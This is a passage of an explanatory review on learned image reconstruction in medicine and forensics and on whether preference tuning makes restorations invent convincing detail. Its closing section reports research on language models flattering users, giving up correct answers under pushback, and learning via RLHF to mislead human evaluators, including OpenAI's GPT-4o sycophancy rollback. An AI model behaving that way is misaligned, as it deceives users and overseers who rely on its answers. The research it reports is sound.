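In *Improving radiologist detection of meniscal abnormality*, Konovalova, Tolpadi and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether image scores predict detection. The menisci are the pads of cartilage in the knee, and tears in them can be small. Using 896 scans, they trained a detector on the original images and ran it on test images from 14 learned reconstructions at eightfold acceleration. The 14 came from two network designs trained with various standard loss functions.

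SSIM over the whole image had a correlation of 0.64 with the detector's average precision, while SSIM calculated only inside the boxes where the detector had reported a lesion had a correlation of 0.81. With the F1 score, another measure of detection, whole-image SSIM had no significant correlation (0.38), but SSIM inside the boxes did (0.65). This makes sense because a torn meniscus covers a tiny part of a knee scan, so a whole-image score mostly reflects bone and muscle. However, the gap between 0.64 and 0.81 is uncertain, because there were only 14 reconstructions and the detector performed similarly on all of them.

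The result suggests that reward designers should give more weight to the comparison with the ground truth in places where disease occurs. Someone would have to mark those places, and the weighting would not help preserve signs of diseases that nobody thought to mark.

Two radiologists also read reconstructed images from 50 of the knees, judging six parts of the menisci in each. They identified 51 of the 66 parts read as abnormal on the original images and wrongly flagged 27 of the 234 read as normal. These errors can't all be attributed to the reconstruction, because the two radiologists agreed only moderately even on the originals (a kappa of 0.41, against 0.39 on the reconstructions). With the detector's boxes on screen, they identified two more abnormal parts and raised five fewer false alarms. The researchers calculate that a reliable test of a 3% improvement could need up to 3,861 cases.

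### Reconstructions that helped readers find lesions

Better-looking reconstructions can also improve detection. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025), Asari, Yasaka and colleagues compared two commercial deep learning methods from Canon. The older one mainly removes noise, while the newer one also performs super-resolution, which creates more risk of false fine detail. Both methods reconstructed images from the same scan data for 47 patients, 21 of whom had brain metastases (117 in total).

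Three readers looked for metastases without knowing which method had produced the images, and saw the two versions of each patient's images at least a week apart. Two other doctors had already identified the true lesions using earlier and later scans, other types of image from the same day, and medical records. A false spot created by the reconstruction would be unlikely to appear in all of these sources.

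Asari and colleagues combined lesions found, false alarms and the readers' confidence into one figure of merit, which works much like the area under an ordinary detection curve. This figure rose from 0.797 with the older method to 0.842 with super-resolution. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.042), but all three readers improved.

The gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. They fell from 0.66 to 0.53 per patient for one reader, from 1.04 to 0.89 for another, and from 0.47 to 0.23 for the third. Only the third reader's change was significant by itself. If super-resolution had been adding spots that looked like metastases, false alarms should have gone up.

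The number of lesions found changed little. Adding the three readers together gives these detection rates:

| Diameter of metastasis | Older method | Super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 145 of 204 (71%) | 154 of 204 (75%) |
| 5 mm to under 10 mm | 90 of 105 (86%) | 90 of 105 (86%) |
| 10 mm or more | 38 of 42 (90%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |

The differences were not statistically significant for any reader. Readers did at least as well with super-resolution as with the older method on the smallest lesions, which a network seems most likely to erase. The figure for large lesions was lower because one reader missed two more of them, which could easily be chance.

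All three readers also rated the super-resolution images higher for overall quality, so the doctors in this study preferred the images on which they made fewer mistakes.

Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit for CT in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*. They printed nine realistic models of a slice of neck, eight of which contained a round lesion 1 cm across and only slightly darker than its surroundings. They chose this size and contrast to be at the edge of what a radiologist can see. They scanned the models at six radiation doses and reconstructed each scan three times, using a learned method, an older iterative method that also reduces noise, and filtered back projection, the traditional calculation.

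Thirteen radiologists, seven of them still in training, each read 936 images. The table shows the area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also shows a stricter version that required the reader to outline the lesion in the right place as well.

| Reconstruction | Detection | Detection with correct location |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 0.671 | 0.313 |
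| Iterative | 0.696 | 0.338 |
| Learned | 0.724 | 0.407 |

The learned method was significantly better than the other two methods on both measures. Its detection score was about the same at the lowest dose (0.725) as at the highest (0.720), although the lowest dose was only about a tenth of the highest. With filtered back projection, the score fell from 0.702 at the highest dose to 0.621 at the lowest.

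These results are encouraging for low-dose CT, but the test was easy for a learned method. Every model had the same anatomy, and the readers knew what they were looking for. Every lesion was round and measured 1 cm, which is large compared with the smallest metastases in Asari and colleagues' patients. The study can't show whether the method would preserve a 3 mm lesion or one with an unusual shape.

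The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to. Asari and colleagues compared two reconstructions of the same measurements, as did Bellmann and colleagues at each dose. Van Lohuizen and colleagues found their large drop only when comparing against a scan with four times as much data, and with equal data their learned method also did slightly better. Together, these studies suggest that a learned reconstruction can help doctors make better use of the data they have, but it is more doubtful whether it can replace data they don't have. Low-dose CT may be an exception for the neck lesions because, Bellmann and colleagues suggest, the surrounding anatomy hid those lesions more than noise did.

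### When readers prefer learned reconstructions

Doctors tend to prefer learned reconstructions, often by a wide margin. In *Multidisciplinary quantitative and qualitative assessment of IDH-mutant gliomas*, Ruff, Bombach and colleagues (2024) scanned each of 25 brain tumour patients twice, once conventionally and once with stronger acceleration and a learned reconstruction that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The accelerated scans took about 30% less time. A neuroradiologist and a radiation oncologist each preferred the learned version for 84% of patients, a neuro-oncologist for 92% and a neurosurgeon for all of them.

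Tumour measurements did not differ significantly between the versions. That is reassuring for large, known tumours, but the doctors weren't searching for unknown ones. Ruff and colleagues advise caution about how good such images look, because different networks can produce different results and it is hard to tell which is true.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Reconstruction* (Allen, Henze Bancroft and colleagues, 2023), four radiologists compared breast MRI scans of 19 patients, made with and without a learned reconstruction from GE Healthcare. They preferred the learned version in 71 of 76 comparisons (93%) because it had less noise and sharper edges. Both qualities also tend to raise no-reference scores for photographs.

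The software has a setting for how much of the estimated noise to remove. In these scans, the contrast between muscle and fat relative to the noise was 4.5 with the ordinary reconstruction, 8.1 when the software removed 75% of the estimated noise, and 12.6 when it removed all of it. Yet the commercial version stops at 75%. Earlier advice was to leave some noise in so that the images keep the appearance radiologists expect. A reward trained on radiologists' preferences would presumably favor some noise too. This might help by discouraging over-smoothed images, but a scan can have the expected grain and still fail to show a lesion that is present.

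Small preference studies are also likely to miss rare errors. Suppose a method adds or removes an important structure in 1 scan out of 100. A study of 25 patients would have a 78% chance of containing no such scan. With 306 scans, the size of the prostate test set, that chance drops to about 5%.

Showing readers the full scan makes their choices much more informative. *PaDIS-MRI* (Sanda, Aali and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion model that learns from small patches of brain scans instead of whole images. For each of 60 cases, three radiologists from the research team saw the full scan and three unlabeled reconstructions at sevenfold acceleration, shown in random order, and chose the reconstruction they considered best for diagnosis. The reconstructions came from the patch-based model, a diffusion model trained on whole images, and a method that involves no training.

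At least two of the three radiologists chose the patch-based model in 55 of the 60 cases (91.7%). If they had chosen at random, it would have won a majority in about 16 cases. The radiologists could see the full scan, so a false or missing vessel had a fair chance of counting against a reconstruction.

This is good evidence that the patch-based model was the best of the three when training data are scarce. Both diffusion models had learned from only 25 or 500 image slices. But the radiologists were not looking for disease in unfamiliar scans, and they could not reject all three reconstructions. Sanda and colleagues used the choices to compare finished models and did not train on them, so the result doesn't show what a reward built from such choices would do.

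### Models tuned on clinicians' choices

*Human-Guided Shade Artifact Suppression in CBCT-to-MDCT Translation via Schrödinger Bridge* (Kang and Park, 2025) trains a model on expert choices. The model is meant to convert cone-beam CT scans, which are common in dentistry, into images that look like ordinary hospital CT. It is also meant to remove shading, the false light or dark patches that cone-beam images often have.

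An existing network had produced converted images from the scans. Experts sorted them into 4,075 good slices and 712 bad ones, based on clinical quality and how much shading remained. Kang and Park trained a diffusion-type model that takes this label as an extra input, so users can request a "good" image. They generated up to 54 versions of each slice by varying the stage of training and the strength of the request. Two experts compared the versions in pairs until one was left, and the winners became new training images. The process needs no reward model, but like preference tuning, it moves the model toward what experts prefer.

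The model worked by the researchers' own measures. It removed all the shading from 96.23% of the test slices that had any, compared with 95.96% for an earlier model that also used human feedback. The difference is less than one slice out of the 99 they tested. On slices that were already good, its output had an SSIM of 0.997 with the reference image.

Kang and Park had no hospital CT scans of the same patients, so they compared their results with converted images that experts had approved, or with the output of the existing network. An SSIM of 0.997 therefore means that the model reproduces an approved image almost perfectly. If the approved image had lost a small fracture, losing it too would not lower the model's score. For slices with bad shading, they treat a larger LPIPS distance from the old image as a sign of success, but any other large change would also increase that distance. Overlap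 with bone outlines drawn by radiologists is a more independent check, and the models scored similarly on it, with 84.0% for the new model and 82.6% and 83.8% for two earlier ones.

The experts based their choices mainly on shading. Some real differences in soft tissue also appear as faint light or dark patches, so a model that learns to remove patches might remove those too. The test set contained scans of only three patients, and none of these measures tests whether a doctor would reach the right diagnosis.

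In *PrefPaint* (2026), Bui, Phung and colleagues tuned an image generator on "like" and "dislike" ratings, using a relative of DPO designed for diffusion models. The model paints an artificial polyp into a picture of the bowel, to provide extra training images for programs that detect polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors miss between 14% and 30% of polyps in screening, and there are few labelled pictures to train these programs on. Unlike an image restoration model, this one is meant to invent detail, and nobody would diagnose a patient from its pictures.

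In a study with 28 participants, the three doctors gave the tuned model's polyps, which were of two types, average scores of 3.7 and 3.5 out of 5. They gave the untuned and rival models no more than about 2. The other participants, mostly computer science students, gave the tuned model 4.4 and 4.3. The doctors were stricter with every model but still preferred the tuned one by a wide margin, so preference tuning does seem able to make medical images more convincing to experts. In a reconstructed scan, this would make a false polyp harder to recognize.

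The artificial polyps are meant for training detectors, but Bui and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on them finds more real polyps. Neither they nor Kang and Park measured diagnostic accuracy after tuning, so these studies provide no direct evidence on whether tuning on clinicians' preferences makes reconstructions safer or more misleading.

Researchers could test how preference tuning affects diagnosis by tuning two copies of one MRI model, one on choices radiologists made with the full scan in view and the other on choices made without it. Different radiologists would then search for disease in images from both copies and from the untuned model, including scans of healthy people. Counting missed and false lesions separately, by size, would show whether making images cleaner had also removed small lesions. The test would also need some diseases absent from the tuning data,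 because even a reward for faithfulness can teach a model to erase rare details.

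## Forensic imaging: court rulings, public cases and laboratory tests

Investigators who restore a picture usually want a detail that the recording doesn't show clearly, such as a face or a digit on a number plate. They also have no ground truth to check the result against, because they can't record the event again with a better camera, whereas a hospital can sometimes rescan a patient.

The evidence on how image restoration fails in forensic work comes from one detailed court ruling, some widely shared pictures and a few tests on faces. None of the companies behind these tools is known to have tuned them on preferences. The evidence therefore shows the harm that invented detail can do, but it can't show that a preference reward caused the tools to invent it.

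### The ruling in Washington v. Puloka

In 2021 a bystander's iPhone recorded about ten seconds of a shooting in Washington state, and prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders. His lawyers wanted the jury to see a version of the video enhanced with the commercial program Topaz Video AI and the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. Their expert argued that the source video had low resolution and a lot of motion blur, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The prosecution objected, and the judge held a hearing.

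Resch describes the testimony in detail in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers. The defence expert was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training. He said the program scaled the video up intelligently and added sharpness and definition. Under cross-examination, he admitted he didn't know what videos the developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI.

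A certified forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding information that was not in the original images and removing some that was. Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024) adds that the changes affected shapes and colours.

The judge excluded the enhanced video on March 29, 2024. Washington courts apply the Frye test, which requires a new technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The judge defined that community as forensic video analysts, not people who make videos for entertainment. On the evidence presented, forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also found that the enhanced video could mislead the jury because it used "opaque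 methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

The jury saw the unenhanced video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence, and no appeal court had reversed the ruling.

The ruling comes from a single trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The defence also had no validation tests of the program and no scientific papers on its forensic reliability. A party that could show low error rates on similar footage would have a much better argument.

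Such a party might still have to explain the manufacturer's advice. Cizek reports in *Detail Versus Fidelity* that the chief executive of Topaz Labs strongly advises against forensic and medical uses of its software. Topaz Labs (2026) now distinguishes "precision" models from generative ones. It cautions that even some video models designed to add less inferred detail may not be the first choice for critical nonfiction work.

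### How ordinary enlargement differs

A program that multiplies the number of pixels by 16 calculates 15 of every 16 pixels the jury sees, and so does ordinary enlargement by the same factor. The reliability of the image therefore depends on where the new values come from, not on how many there are.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes guidance for forensic examiners, describes the standard enlargement methods in *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023). Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies existing pixels. Bilinear enlargement calculates each new pixel from four neighbours, and bicubic from sixteen. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 200, bilinear enlargement might put 125, 150 and 175 between them. A digit that is a grey smear in the recording will still be smeared after enlargement with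 any of these methods.

These methods can still mislead. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives a round tyre jagged edges, while the other two can blur edges or put a halo around them. For small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hand, SWGDE suggests nearest neighbour because it is less likely to distort the object's shape. An examiner can still explain each method and repeat it exactly. SWGDE advises caution with machine-learning methods because it can be hard to identify and replicate what they did. SWGDE's *Current Documents* list still includes this guidance, dated December 2025.

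SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* require examiners making any enhancement to preserve the original, work on a copy, and present the result as a processed image. Examiners must also document their steps well enough for someone with comparable training to extract comparable information.

A restored image can be reproducible and still be wrong. If an examiner records the software version, settings and random seed, rerunning a diffusion model with them can often produce the same false digit. If preference tuning made different seeds produce that digit too, an opposing expert would be less likely to discover that it was a guess.

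Resch advises lawyers to ask whether the other side tried several settings and why it chose the version it did. Suppose the middle digit of a number plate was really a 1, but the model produces 0, 1 and 8 equally often. Someone who wants an 8 and runs the model five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Choosing among outputs by hand can therefore have much the same effect as tuning the model with a reward that favours an 8.

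### What lawyers take from the mathematics

In legal advice, Resch cites Cohen and colleagues' theorem on realism and uncertainty. Resch concludes that generative models "necessarily" become less certain about the scene as they make images look more realistic, and that this uncertainty appears as hallucinations.

That goes further than the theorem, which sets only a minimum. A court can't use the theorem to determine how likely a particular digit is to be false. A lawyer could more safely argue that several digits fit the recording and that the program showed only one.

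Resch's advice for recognizing AI enhancement may also become less useful. He tells lawyers to look for waxy skin, tattoos or logos that change between frames, glasses that merge into a face, and sharp teeth in a mouth that was blurred and closed. Preference tuning can remove some of these faults, as the repaired rewards did with painted-looking faces, so a tuned program might produce fewer warning signs while still inventing plausible details. Resch notes that a video without visible artefacts may still have been enhanced.

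Changes between frames are especially useful because they can show which details in the model's output are guesses. If a program kept a tattoo steady throughout a video, the result would look more professional, but viewers would be less likely to notice if the tattoo was a guess.

### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts have no evidence rule specifically for AI output. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it may not apply when someone presents AI output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability requirement to such output.

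The committee responsible for the federal evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comments were mixed. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

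Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that the committee, which he chairs, revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to advance it until experts had examined it at an autumn meeting. LexVisio gives the meeting date as October 15. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

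Under the revised draft, anyone offering AI output without an expert would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and that a reliable method produced it. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, unless there was other convincing proof, such as validation tests. They would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft rule would not have applied to Puloka's case, which was in a state court and already involved an expert. It might apply when a police officer sharpens a still in an app and can't explain how the app works. But it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it, and a prosecutor could argue that the still is just a copy of the recording.

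Resch recommends challenging that argument. The federal rules define a duplicate as something that "accurately reproduces the original", and he argues that a program that adds and removes detail doesn't meet that definition. If a court agrees, the party offering the picture has to justify it some other way, usually by showing that the method is reliable.

The committee's draft note suggests judging reliability by asking, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the training data suit the population in the case, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. According to the note, a system that nobody can explain might still qualify if validation studies show a low error rate.

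That seems more useful than demanding a fully transparent model, which Resch also favours. Transparency could show why a program produced a 0, but it couldn't restore the information needed to tell a 0 from a 1. For a preference-tuned program, the studies would have to test the tuned version, because tuning can change accuracy considerably, as it did in *FoA-SR*.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

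A real frame with an invented face might count as fabricated in part, though the committee wrote the draft with deepfakes in mind. The challenger may be able to show that someone used a generative program, but would find it much harder to show that a particular detail is false without an original.

Furman reports that the committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few deepfakes. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That number is not very informative about enhanced pictures, which the people offering them as evidence may sincerely believe are accurate.

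### AI-sharpened pictures in the news

After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" in a cap and sunglasses. Users of the social network X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. Authorities later arrested a suspect and released his mugshot, which people could compare with the sharpened pictures.

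When Grok sharpened an image of a man, it created images of a different person, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. It also turned a US flag on the man's shirt into a white patch with random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned a man who looked like the president of Venezuela.

DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) examined one widely shared AI version of the FBI's picture and found a watch that the man wasn't wearing in the original, a meaningless symbol on his cap, and a bystander who wasn't there.

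The picture also misled a sheriff's office in Utah, which posted it as a "much clearer image of the suspect" and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. Other people compared the picture with the mugshot, saw differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure, and concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Invented detail can therefore cast doubt on the right suspect, in addition to the risk of implicating an innocent person.

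Anyone could easily disprove the false watch by comparing it with the FBI's picture. The face was much harder to check because the blurred original fitted many faces, so the mugshot was its first good test.

An analyst quoted by PolitiFact attributes such failures to patterns and biases in the training images. Those images do affect which face a model invents, but different ones couldn't have revealed what the camera didn't record.

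Information was even more clearly missing in a case from January 2026, when a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how users asked Grok to "unmask" him and how rumours about his identity spread along with the resulting pictures. Lead Stories' *Photos Unmasked ICE Agent Involved in Renee Good Shooting Made by Grok* (2026) traced several of these pictures to screenshots of a video in which he was wearing the mask.

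A newspaper later identified the agent, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*. If one of the pictures had resembled him, it would have been mostly luck, because the camera did not record the part of his face behind the mask.

Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and an enhanced frame from a blurry video of the scene spread online. Some people thought it showed a gun in his hand. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) compared the frame with the original videos and found that an agent had already disarmed him by then. The enhancement may not have created the impression of a gun, because people can also misread a blurry frame.

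Other errors were obvious. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* noted that one agent's hand was where a kneeling officer's head should have been. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told AFP that the image was an enhancement of a real frame and that AI enhancement tends to invent details. Because the picture showed a real scene with false details, neither "genuine" nor "fake" would describe it accurately.

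In the Kirk and Pretti cases, viewers could eventually compare the enhanced pictures with a mugshot or other videos. Most blurry recordings are never checked this way. These cases also can't show how often enhancement fails, because journalists look for pictures that have spread widely and caused confusion.

The public cases also do not separate the effect of a preference reward from other causes. Grok is a general-purpose system, and in *LL-Bench* such systems hallucinated more often than conventional restoration models. Users chose which results to share, and the sheriff's caption suggests that clarity was a large part of the appeal.

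### Face searches on restored images

A face recognition system compares a picture with a database and returns a list of the most similar people. If restoration changes the face, the right person can drop off the list or someone else can move up it.

In an example from NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a search with the original security-camera picture returned the correct person's mugshot, though with a low score, but a search with the enlarged and deblurred version did not return it. Over-sharpening had changed the shape of the mouth, and the program had added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth.

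This is only one example, but it shows that a picture can look better to a person and work worse in a search. NIST likewise advises users to optimize a picture for the recognition system rather than for appearance. A preference reward based on appearance would therefore tune a restoration model toward the wrong goal for this task.

Some of NIST's other examples come from GFPGAN, a face restoration model published in 2021, before preference tuning became common in restoration. They range from obviously distorted faces to convincing ones with false features. NIST warns that the results depend on the training data and may misrepresent a person's age or racial features. It doesn't describe any of its examples as the result of preference tuning.

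NIST says a restored picture may sometimes help find the right person. But it tells examiners to use generative tools with extreme caution, and to use only the original picture when deciding whether a candidate is a possible match.

This rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove all the risk, because the restoration may already have determined who was on the list of candidates. If the original is very blurred, an innocent person who resembles the invented face may also seem compatible with the original.

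Norman and Farid, in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, set out to test when restoration preserves a person's identity well enough for forensic face recognition. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) examined a diffusion model that receives a written prompt with each picture, instructing it to "preserve facial identity" and produce an "ultra-high-definition portrait". If the picture lacks the person's features, the model can produce such a portrait only by inventing them, and changing the prompt can't recover the real ones.

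A useful test would measure how often searches find the right person and how often they return a convincing wrong one. It should include searches for people who aren't in the database, since an offender may have no mugshot on file.

A higher recognition rate isn't enough to justify using restored faces, because wrong matches can increase even faster than correct ones. In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches, and the offender is in the database in half of them. With the original pictures, the system finds 150 offenders and returns 10 convincing wrong matches. With restored pictures, it finds 250 offenders but returns 100 convincing wrong matches, so the share of leads pointing to the wrong person rises from 6% to 29%.

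The studies of preference-tuned face models don't show whether tuning leads to more matches to the wrong person either. They report the average angle between the restored and original faces, which could fall even if wrong matches became more frequent.

### Restored number plates

Number plates are easier to test because the right answer is a short string. But high accuracy on single characters can lead people to overestimate accuracy on whole plates. If a model restores each of seven characters correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole plate right only 70% of the time. At 90% per character, it gets fewer than half of plates right. If every restored plate looks equally sharp, nobody can tell from the images which ones are wrong.

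A list of possible plates would often help police more than one clear picture. If one digit could be a 0, a 1 or an 8, they could look up all three plates and compare the registered vehicles with the colour and model of the car in the recording. A restoration model that always shows the most attractive digit would hide the other two possibilities.

Researchers could test preference tuning by photographing license plates with known numbers at different distances, then restoring the photos with the same model before and after tuning. They would count the wrong characters in the restored images and ask readers how confident they were in each character. If readers confidently accepted more wrong characters after tuning, that would be direct evidence that tuning had made the model more misleading.

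### Cameras that change the picture

Advice to return to the original picture assumes the original is trustworthy. Amped Software's *Fifty Shades of Fake* (2026) warns that cameras' built-in AI processing can alter a picture before investigators receive it. Amped sells forensic software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the concern follows from how these cameras work. If a phone fills in detail on a distant number plate as it takes the photograph, the original file may already contain a false digit.

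The usual integrity checks establish that a file is complete and that nobody has changed it since an examiner acquired it. They wouldn't detect a digit invented at capture, because the false digit was there from the start. The photographer might also honestly testify that the picture was unedited.

Amped also mentions new AI-based compression methods, which could create a similar problem when someone stores or sends a file. In both situations, the examiner may receive only the finished picture, without the data the program used to make it. The examiner then couldn't run the checks that Iagaru and colleagues developed for restorations, because those checks require the original measurements.

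*Hallucination Score* connects phone photography with reward tuning, but its reward was meant to reduce invented detail. Its experiments don't show that any phone on sale uses this or another preference reward.

A phone could reduce the problem by saving the sensor data along with the finished photograph. An examiner could then enlarge that data with an ordinary method and check whether it contains the digit.

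## How far the comparison with language models holds

Image restoration borrowed preference tuning from language models, where researchers have studied its effect on truthfulness for longer. In both fields, tuning rewards outputs that people, or scoring models trained on people's ratings, can't fully check. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question may approve of a confident paragraph that gets it wrong, just as someone who never saw the original photograph may approve of a restored image with a sharp but incorrect digit.

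Language models produce falsehoods in at least two ways, with different causes. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true, such as dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. Hallucination is stating a plausible falsehood instead of admitting uncertainty, such as making up a date of birth that the user had no reason to prefer. Invented detail in a restored image could resemble either one.

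### Rewards that favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study of the problem, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

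OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

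OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues tuned the restoration model SeeSR on squared error and MUSIQ, both PSNR and MUSIQ improved while the hallucination score got much worse.

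Mistakes may be harder to catch in image restoration, though. OpenAI caught its mistake within days, partly through user feedback, because people can recognize flattery without knowing the right answer. Someone who sees a clean but wrong digit in a restored image has no reason to suspect an error unless they already know the correct one.

### When preference training makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula that predicts the brick walls, in which tuning multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. In the notation used for the walls, tuning changes that chance by

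$$p_{\text{tuned}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the answers that agree, $m_0$ is the average over those that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers.

The formula works for any feature of an output, including brick. With the reward that favours brick, $p$ is 0.2, $m_1$ is 7.39, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.28. The share of brick rises by 0.45, from 20% to 65%, as in the earlier calculation.

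The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is evenly split and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. The effect is therefore fairly small for a language model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and for a restoration model with a clear input.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

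They then drew several ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made the kept answer sycophantic more often on questions where the reward was higher for agreement, and less often on the others. So the same reward model can make a language model more truthful on one question and less truthful on another, just as a reward for brick helps when most of the walls are brick. One weakness is that the researchers measured the reward on responses written to order, which may differ from those a model would give unprompted.

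Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy, which is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ for each agreeing answer. In the wall example the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the reward for brick. They have not trained a model with the penalty. To use it, a restoration team would need a detector for the detail in question, which is feasible for brick but not for details nobody thought to list.

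### How much of it comes from preference tuning

Other evidence suggests that preference tuning is only part of the cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from raw text predictors to finished assistants. They gave each version multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly it held its answer by the gap

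$$\text{gap} = \log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" usually shrinks the gap in natural log probability between a model's own answer and B. The push is the size of that reduction. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20. The gap is 1.1, so a push of 1.5 makes B the new answer. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, the gap is 4.6 and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The second model looks less sycophantic only because it was more confident in its answer before the suggestion.

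By this measure, a claim in the question already influenced the raw models, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. But the raw models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". After the same reply, the finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

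This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference tuning. DPO then made the Tülu 3 models give in less often, while the OLMo 2 models gave in more often after each stage. The study covers mainly small models and short answers, so larger assistants that reason before answering may behave differently.

The later training stages multiplied a language model's lead for its preferred answer by a factor of between 2 and 20, but changed its accuracy far less. The finished assistants typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above the share they got right. Restoration has a close counterpart in DP2O-SR, where outputs vary less between seeds. If that smaller variation extends to content, users could mistake consistency for accuracy, as they could with a language model's confidence.

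These tests measure whether a model changes its answer, not how people experience the change. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize sycophancy research in general for not evaluating human perception. Restoration research has the opposite gap, since many studies measure what people like but few test whether they were misled.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

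*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the closest counterpart to the experiments with faithful and pleasing rewards, because it compares an imperfect reward with one based only on correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older form of preference tuning, which uses a separate reward model. The researchers suspected that their imperfect reward was training models to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses. To test this, they trained instead on a perfect reward, which counted only whether an answer was correct or a program passed every test.

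With the perfect reward, the models were correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so evaluators found its explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. The researchers conclude that the imperfect reward had taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, and that the perfect reward had fewer side effects.

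*FoA-SR* found a similar split in images, where the faithful reward raised PSNR but lowered the MUSIQ score. In both fields, a model can become more accurate without becoming more appealing, and anyone who judges by appeal would miss the improvement.

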